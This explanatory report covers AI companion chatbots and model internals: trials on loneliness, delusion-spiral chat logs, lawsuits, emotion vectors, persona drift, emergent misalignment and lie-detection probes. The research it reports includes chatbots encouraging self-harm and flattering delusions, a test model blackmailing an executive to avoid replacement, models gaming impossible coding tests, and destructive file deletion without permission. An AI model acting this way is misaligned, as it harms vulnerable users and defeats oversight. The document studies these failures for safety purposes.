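In this randomised trial, the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the results don't show that long hours with a chatbot make people lonely. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are going through a divorce. They use the chatbot for half an hour a day and score 6 out of 10 for loneliness, while the other 80 use it for five minutes and score 3. The heavy users would score twice as high for loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the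 start would help, but it wouldn't account for a divorce that began in the second week. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off without one. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by capping it for half of the people who already talk for hours.

Longer studies have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed strongly engaged had lower wellbeing, and the link ran mainly through spending less time with people in person. This looks very much like Daniel. The effect was small, though. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each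 standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Very intense use was therefore associated with slightly lower wellbeing by this route. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. People may have withdrawn from their friends because of the chatbot, or turned to it after losing friends. More than 60 per cent of the original users didn't answer the follow-up survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

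In a small randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot did not significantly change people's social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, and they tended to have wanted company when the study began. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, adds that the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks after the trial.

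### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. In one randomised trial, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot was better than waiting, which is what many people who want a therapist have to do, but the trial doesn't show that it was as good as a therapist, or that a companion designed to keep people chatting would work as well.

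Studies have found conflicting effects of chatbots on loneliness. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites one study in which using a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. But in a trial with 296 first-semester university students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)). Chatbots might comfort people briefly without making them less lonely over weeks. This could explain both results, and it would fit the fading improvements in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured.

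A researcher gave the students who texted each other somebody to talk to. Many lonely people have no one to arrange that for them, and if they have no friends, a chatbot can't displace any. Namvarpour and colleagues found that Reddit users describe chatbots as a source of comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations. Nguyen and colleagues report that some users also credit companion chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. These accounts have the same weakness as Daniel's, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. But it would be inconsistent to believe users who say a chatbot harmed them and dismiss those who say it helped.

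*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions about ChatGPT. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately sought its affirming answers as emotional support. Others described depending on its validation and compared this to addiction. The researchers conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. That seems right about warmth and reassurance, but a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with everything they believe.

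### Inside delusional spirals

In some of the conversations that Moore and colleagues examined, the chatbot did serious damage by agreeing with the user. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, had a language model label all 391,562 messages, and checked 560 of the labels by hand. The model agreed with the researchers only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other.

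Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. One user wrote a ritual message with a chatbot's help and pasted it into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot then wrote that the message had created a form of consciousness. Another user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

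When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

Attachment and delusion often appeared together in the logs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations. Romance may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have given it more time to develop. Language models can also drift from their assistant persona in conversations with distressed users.

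These logs show in detail how such conversations go, but not how often they happen. Moore and colleagues selected people who had been harmed and had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users. Flattery might appear in 80 per cent of a chatbot's messages to a happy user as well. To find out how common the patterns are, researchers need ordinary conversations, such as the 1.5 million that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

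Nearly 90 per cent of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since had several successors. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models behave better by giving them excerpts from the same logs and having them write the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, far less than the 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o when it was run again on the same excerpts. The rate in the original replies was 86.2 per cent, but comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly.

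Progress varied by company and behaviour, and long conversations remained a problem. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, and 41.1 per cent of the time if the researchers had added 350 earlier messages to the conversation.

Results for the better models were more favourable in a test with simulated users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) paired conversations in which a distressed user had a delusion with similar ones in which the user was only distressed. With a delusional user, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies, while three smaller models did so in 53 to 61 per cent. The smaller models could still recognise the user's distress, but they often stopped suggesting help when the user expressed it as part of a delusion. Each conversation had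 only 16 turns, so the good results may not hold for someone who has been talking to the same chatbot for months.

### How approval can feed dependence

No developer has to want dependent users in order to produce them. Post-training usually relies on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations, which is exactly when Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking chatbots most appealing. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a warm reply when they first see it, but only 53 would prefer it after a month of similar replies. In the standard preference model described earlier, the warm reply's advantage in score is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose it:

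First impression: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

After a month: ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Developers who collect only users' first impressions will reward warmth more than three times as strongly as those users' settled opinions would justify. They are more likely to end up with a moderately warm chatbot than an extremely affectionate one, because people dislike extreme affection from a chatbot. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment in the trial.

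Steering towards relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = +1.5. Making a chatbot friendlier may therefore also make it agree with users more, which makes it more pleasant to return to than a friend who disagrees with them.

User approval can mislead a developer, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In May, the company explained that the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.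 Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it and no release check tested specifically for sycophancy.

This is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce sycophancy, but weaker evidence about dependence, which takes longer than three days to develop. OpenAI published no figures on whether anyone became dependent. Withdrawing the update didn't solve the broader problem, since it lasted only a few days and is unlikely to account for most of the GPT-4o messages in the delusion logs. There is some evidence for each step from approval to warmth, from warmth to attachment and from attachment to harm, but there is least for the last, and nobody has followed the same users through all three.

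Some companies make the problem worse by design. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye, for example by making the user feel guilty. These messages significantly increased engagement, which a company would count as a success if it judges its product by how long people stay.

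### Deaths, lawsuits and Character.AI

The most serious claims about dependence have come from bereaved families. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024, and his mother sued Character.AI later that year. According to Nguyen and colleagues, her lawsuit alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the service's characters, withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. It also accuses the company of sexually and emotionally abusing him. More families brought similar cases.

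According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and bring bad publicity. Because these cases were settled, no court ruled on their central allegation, that the chatbots had caused a death.

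OpenAI has faced similar claims. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide in 2025. That November, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against the company over dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These too are allegations, but the deaths are not in dispute, and chat logs can show what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. It is much harder to establish that a person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently, especially if they were already ill or in distress.

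Trials like Kirk and colleagues' can't show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death. If a chatbot contributed to one death per million users, the expected number of such deaths in a trial of 2,000 people would be 0.002. A trial that finds no harm on average therefore doesn't rule out harm to one vulnerable teenager. Companies don't have to wait for proof before acting. Character.AI ended open-ended roleplay for users under 18, and OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people at risk. Some US states have also passed laws on companion chatbots.

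Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The company had large legal bills, but it also spent far more on running its chatbots than it earned, as Harrison Dupré's report of 2 December explains. The bankruptcy therefore does not show whether the lawsuits were justified.

Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed users to another harm, the possible sale of their chats. People tell a chatbot more when they feel close to it, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial the warm versions made participants more comfortable sharing personal information. Character.AI held chats from about 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and put the chats up for sale with the rest of the business. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would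 never sell’ data, AGs say*). The first bidder offered $10 million and had been incorporated only the day before Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré, the judge let the bid open the auction only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

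## Emotions and personas represented inside models

Behaviours as different as a chatbot flattering a lonely user and an agent cheating on a programming task may come from the same things inside the model, such as its representations of emotions or of the character it is playing. If so, developers could use the same methods to reduce mundane and catastrophic risks, and what they learn from ordinary conversations could help them prevent a loss of control. The evidence comes from research on emotion vectors and personas, and from experiments in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples made it behave badly in general.

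### How researchers found 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each one, fed the stories back into the model and calculated a vector for each emotion from the resulting activations. Finally, they removed patterns that also occur in neutral text.

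van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, describe the last step in detail, because they had to reconstruct the method to try it on two open models. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, or 1,539 in all, and 40 neutral texts. The researchers found the directions in which activations for the neutral texts varied most, and kept enough of them to account for half the variation. They then subtracted the part of each emotion's average that lay along those directions:

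v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

Here u is the average for one emotion and each p is a neutral direction of length 1. Suppose sad stories average (5, 2), and neutral texts differ mainly along (1, 0), perhaps because some are more formal than others. The first number then says little about sadness, and the subtraction removes it:

(5, 2) − 5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2)

Sofroniew and colleagues checked their emotion vectors on a large collection of documents, and each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In a subtler test, they changed only the dose in a message from a user who says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector's activation just before the model's reply increased and the "calm" vector's decreased. The rest of the message stayed the same, so the vectors can't simply be responding to frightening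 words.

The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and adding such a vector while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

These readings mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. While the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character. A high reading for "desperate" may therefore reflect a character, the user or the assistant. The experiments show that the model represents desperation and that this representation affects its output. Both could be true whether or not the model has any experiences, so the experiments don't show that it feels anything.

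### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of tests like this one. The "desperate" reading rose sharply as the model wrote that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive.

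Steering showed that the vector helped cause the behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so removing every unpleasant emotion would not have made the model safer. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail in these tests. The percentages therefore show how the vectors affect a version prone to blackmail, but are weak evidence of how dangerous the released version is.

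Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. After its correct solution proved too slow, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. The model cheated more often when the researchers added the "desperate" vector and less often when they added the "calm" one.

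When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical, so someone who read only the text would have had no warning.

The same team found that adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. This fits poorly with the idea of a shared cause, because "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy. A company that steered its model towards calm to make its agents safer might also make its chatbot more likely to agree with a user's delusions.

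### How well the results carry over to other models

Other models have similar emotion vectors. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. In Claude, the main direction along which the emotion vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. At the best layer in each model, van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, though with one set of stories Gemma's correlation fell almost to zero a few layers later. They did not steer either model, so they can't say whether the vectors affect the models' behaviour.

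The effects of steering are less consistent. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which the user first gives an opinion, and counted how often the model chose the answer that matched it. On political questions, the model agreed with the user 78 per cent of the time without steering. Steering towards more intense emotion raised this to 84 per cent, and steering towards less intense emotion lowered it to 61 per cent. On philosophical questions, the range was only 65 to 71 per cent.

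Pleasantness had a more erratic effect. On questions about language research, steering the model toward either more or less pleasant emotion reduced agreement. More pleasant emotion thus made this model less sycophantic, whereas it made Claude more so.

Sun and colleagues suggest that emotion steering works partly through word choice. Words such as "yes" and "sure" have their own positions among the emotion directions, so steering can make them more likely, and a reply that begins with "yes" will probably go on to agree. However, they tested this explanation on a different behaviour, and how it would apply to multiple-choice answers is less obvious. If the explanation is even partly right, a vector labelled with an emotion may change behaviour without involving anything like an emotion.

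### What the emotion vectors represent

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview complicated the link between emotion and bad behaviour. Its researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and let an earlier version of the model continue.

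Adding emotion vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did adding vectors for caution or perfectionism. The researchers suspect that positive emotion vectors lead the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to stop and think.

This need not contradict the blackmail result. The model resorted to blackmail when it had almost no options left, but it deleted files without checking first when it had a clear way forward. Calm could plausibly help in the first situation and hurt in the second.

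Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People describe someone who is running out of options as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also pick up that situation, which may be what drives the model's behaviour.

As evidence, Peiris cites a case where Mythos Preview tried to prove something that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction makes no sense here because the model had achieved nothing. But a student who hands in a wrong proof without noticing the mistake may also feel satisfied, so the case fits both explanations.

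Peiris also proposes a better test, which is to examine the same episodes with features that researchers found without using emotion labels. If features for the situation or for cheating become active before "desperate" does, desperation is more likely to be a by-product. The answer matters for safety because an alarm based on emotion vectors would miss dangerous behaviour in situations that people don't usually describe in emotional terms.

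Goldenberg and Gross object to Sofroniew and colleagues' term for these patterns, "functional emotions". Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such broad and lasting change in Claude, and would say only that it has learned to represent emotional concepts. They are probably right that the term suggests too much, but the vectors changed the blackmail rate whatever we call them.

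### The direction that separates the assistant from other characters

Lu and colleagues compared the assistant with 275 roles that versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama can play, including consultant, teenager, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions for playing a role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for the role.

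They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, this direction had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at the other. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end. The researchers therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" that runs from the average of the other roles to the default assistant.

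Researchers found nearly the same main directions in Gemma before post-training. When they steered pre-trained models towards the assistant persona, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training apparently builds the assistant largely out of human characters the model already learned in pre-training.

It doesn't hold the model to the assistant persona very firmly, though. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, which the researchers call persona drift.

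Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant persona. It moved away when users confided something painful or insisted that it describe what its existence was like. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the latest message. A long, intimate conversation keeps it away from the assistant persona because the user keeps sending intimate messages, and a practical question may bring it back.

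The experiments don't explain why these subjects have this effect, but pre-training may be the reason. In most writing, people tell painful secrets to a friend, a lover or a priest, and machines that describe their inner lives are characters in science fiction. A model trained to predict such text may start to write like the confidant or the fictional machine.

Other evidence suggests that models treat vulnerable users differently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) gave seven models posts from two Reddit forums, presenting each post either as a stranger's account or as the user's own. For example, a model might say that a stranger was wrong to skip a friend's wedding over a petty quarrel, but tell a user who did the same that the situation was complicated. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism of the user, especially if the user seemed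 lonely or distressed. They often became evasive instead of agreeing outright. The study compared answers, not activations, so it doesn't show whether persona drift was responsible.

Drifting away from the assistant persona can lead a model to adopt a harmful character, but it doesn't always. In Qwen, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gave more harmful replies after playing the demon.

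### Keeping the model close to the assistant

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading along the Assistant Axis, a method they call activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of a vector every time. Capping changes the activation h only if its reading along the axis v is below the minimum, τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the earlier example, v = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (3, 1) give a reading of 3. If the minimum is 4, the reading is 1 too low, so the formula adds v once and gives (3.8, 1.6), which has a reading of 4. If the reading had been 5, the formula would have left the activation unchanged. The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's typical reading and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This didn't reduce the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

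They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it responded more cautiously to the theory and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama encouraged an isolated, suicidal user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and gently suggested contact with other people.

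These results are promising, but they come from a few selected conversations with simulated users. The replays also reused the original user messages, although a real person might have responded differently to a better reply. Lu and colleagues counted harmful replies on a large scale only in tests of deliberate attacks on the models' safeguards. We therefore can't estimate from their study how often capping would protect a distressed person.

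### How narrow training can cause general misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such statements.

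Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This suggests that the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant's character.

Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Say the model initially treats the assistant as helpful with 99.9 per cent probability and malicious with 0.1 per cent. A helpful assistant would supply flawed code without a warning 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, and a malicious one would do it 90 per cent of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 90:

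Odds after one example: (0.001 / 0.999) × 90 ≈ 0.09

Odds after three examples: (0.001 / 0.999) × 90³ ≈ 730

After three examples, the malicious character is far more likely, and a malicious character would behave badly outside programming too. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. Training favours changes that make the examples more probable, and changing the character is an efficient way to do that, although training doesn't literally calculate these odds.

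Other researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports. In some open models, up to 40 per cent of answers to general questions were misaligned. A team at OpenAI looked for the cause in model activations and found a feature they called a "toxic persona", which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

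Narrow training on bad examples makes a model more misaligned in some areas than in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before this training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. The bad examples therefore seem to strengthen tendencies the model already had.

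Some of those tendencies appear very early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for vectors for "evil" and "sycophantic" at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They could extract them after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and vectors from early versions could still steer the finished model. Training on people's preferences made steering towards either trait less effective but did not remove the vectors. Sycophancy is thus partly a trait learned from text, which raters may later encourage or discourage.

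### Do mundane and dangerous behaviours have the same causes?

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that mundane and existential risks can have the same cause. Training a model to give bad medical advice, a mundane risk, also made it express hostility to humanity. A developer who carelessly trained a model on a large set of bad answers could produce both problems at once.

But the examples were deliberately and consistently bad, and the researchers mostly measured the models' written answers to questions, which are quite different from a plan to escape control. The result also doesn't explain every mundane failure. A model that invents a chemist's birthday usually does so because it lacks the information and its training rewarded guessing. A malicious character isn't needed to explain this error, and correcting the character wouldn't supply the missing date.

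Other findings suggest that these problems don't have a single cause. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after post-training and found that it cheated on tasks and went beyond the user's request more often, while deception and destructive actions decreased slightly. If one internal fault caused all of these behaviours, they should have risen or fallen together. The researchers also had difficulty tracing the changes to general internal mechanisms. In some cases they traced them to training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour, which suggests that developers may have to find and fix some of these problems one at a time. Steering with emotion vectors isn't a single remedy either, since steering towards pleasant, calm emotions helped with some problems and made others worse.

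It is also a mistake to infer from a steering experiment that a vector causes much harm in ordinary use. Suppose an agent cheats on 5 per cent of tasks, and a strong "desperate" reading raises this to 50 per cent. If the reading is that strong in only one task out of 1,000, the overall rate is

0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 5.05%

Removing desperation entirely would then prevent only about one case of cheating in 100. To estimate the real share, researchers need to know how often and how strongly the vector activates without steering. The Mythos Preview study has some evidence from real sessions without steering, in which readings for positive emotions were higher on average before destructive actions than before harmless alternatives. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the steering results.

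These findings also come from only a few models. The blackmail and cheating results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results on destructive actions from another model by the same company, and the Assistant Axis from three open models that were not among the most advanced even when the study appeared. Lu and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which now do most of the work as agents. A distressed user or a long programming task may not push such a model in the same direction as the models tested.

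The evidence suggests that mundane and dangerous behaviours both draw on characters and emotions that models learn in pre-training. Researchers can study both kinds of behaviour with the same tools, and a single fault in training can sometimes cause both. This doesn't mean that a sycophantic model is secretly dangerous, or that a company that has stopped its chatbot from flattering users has made its agents safer.

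### Steering to increase attachment

Any method that can make a chatbot less seductive can also make it more seductive. Kirk and colleagues steered their chatbot in both directions to measure a danger, but a company that wanted people to keep coming back could set its own chatbot to the steering strength at which attachment peaked.

Users would find this kind of steering hard to resist, because asking a strongly steered model to change its manner often fails. They might not notice it either, because steering can change what a model does while its writing looks normal. For example, when Claude was steered, it cheated while its writing stayed composed.

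None of these studies shows that a company steers its chatbot to increase attachment. Companies can already make a chatbot warmer through training or instructions, but steering would give them finer control. Outsiders can't see whether a company steers a closed model, but they can score the model's replies for warmth and sycophancy and compare each new version with the last. This could reveal that a company had made its chatbot more seductive, though not which method it had used.

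## Detecting falsehood and concealment from a model's internal states

Some dangers are not visible in the text a model writes. A made-up drug dose looks like a real one, and an agent that is hiding something will probably sound normal. Researchers therefore look for signs of falsehood in the model's activations. The signs they can find depend on what the model represents when it produces a false statement.

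### Sincere error and insincere assertion

A model makes a sincere error when it says something false that it represents as true, and an insincere assertion when it says something that it represents as false. ChatGPT once relied on a small website and put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. This was presumably a sincere error, with nothing in the model's activations marking the answer as false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and a belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

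A perfect lie detector would miss the Burke County mistake, because what the model said matched what it represented internally, so somebody would have to check the address to catch the mistake. Most misinformation from chatbots probably comes from mistakes like this or from guessing. By contrast, a model that knew it was pursuing aims its developers hadn't intended would have to lie if they asked about them, and its activations might reveal the lie. But it could also conceal its aims by leaving things out, which a probe for false statements might not detect.

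Guessing falls somewhere between lying and honest error. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one in its activations. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talking without caring whether what one says is true. Similarly, a model that invents a chemist's birthday doesn't represent another date as the right one, but its activations may still contain a signal that it lacks the answer.

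### How researchers build a probe

To build a truth probe, researchers first collect statements they can confidently label as true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Japan". A deception probe needs examples of the model lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

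The researchers then run each example through the model, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a linear classifier. This is usually a logistic regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that make the following probability high for the false examples and low for the true ones:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose fitting gives w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3.9. A statement with activations (3, 1) then scores 3.0 − 3.9 = −0.9, which corresponds to a 29 per cent probability of being false. The researchers also choose a threshold above which the probe flags a statement.

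Finally, researchers test the probe on new topics. A probe trained on statements about cities might have learned only that Lyon and France often appear together, which wouldn't help it judge statements about Spanish vocabulary or chemistry. Even a good result on new topics doesn't show that the probe detects truth if the new examples share some other feature with the old ones. Reliance on such features has turned out to be the main weakness of these probes.

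### Why most alarms may be false

Imagine that an agent writes 100,000 messages, of which 100 are lies. A probe catches 73 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the honest messages:

Lies caught: 100 × 0.73 = 73

False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Share of alarms that are real: 73 / (73 + 999) ≈ 7%

About 93 in 100 alarms are false, even though the probe correctly classifies 99 per cent of honest messages. If 10,000 of the messages were lies, 89 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The same probe can therefore perform very well on a test set that is half lies and still be nearly useless as proof that a particular message is a lie when lies are rare.

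The message counts are invented, but the probe's error rates are realistic. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. The correction hardly matters in this example, as it lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 9 to 7 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help far more, raising that share from 7 to 42 per cent.

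A probe like this could still help decide what to investigate, since 1,072 flagged messages are much easier to check than 100,000. But the people who check them need other evidence, such as a record of what the agent did, because a good lie will look honest to them too if they only read the messages.

### How models register what they know

Some of the best evidence about hallucination concerns whether a model recognises the person or thing it is asked about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features with only a few active at a time, to look for features that distinguished known entities from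 unknown ones.

"Do I Know This Entity?" found one feature that became active for known players, films, cities and songs, and another that became active for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" the second. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller of two Gemma models refuse almost every question, even about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

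Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to answer that it doesn't have enough information. When a name is familiar, "known entity" features suppress this default, and the model answers. This works well for Michael Jordan, because the model has learned a lot about him. It fails when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, because the features still suppress the refusal and the model produces a plausible guess. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Suppressing the "known" features made it decline to answer.

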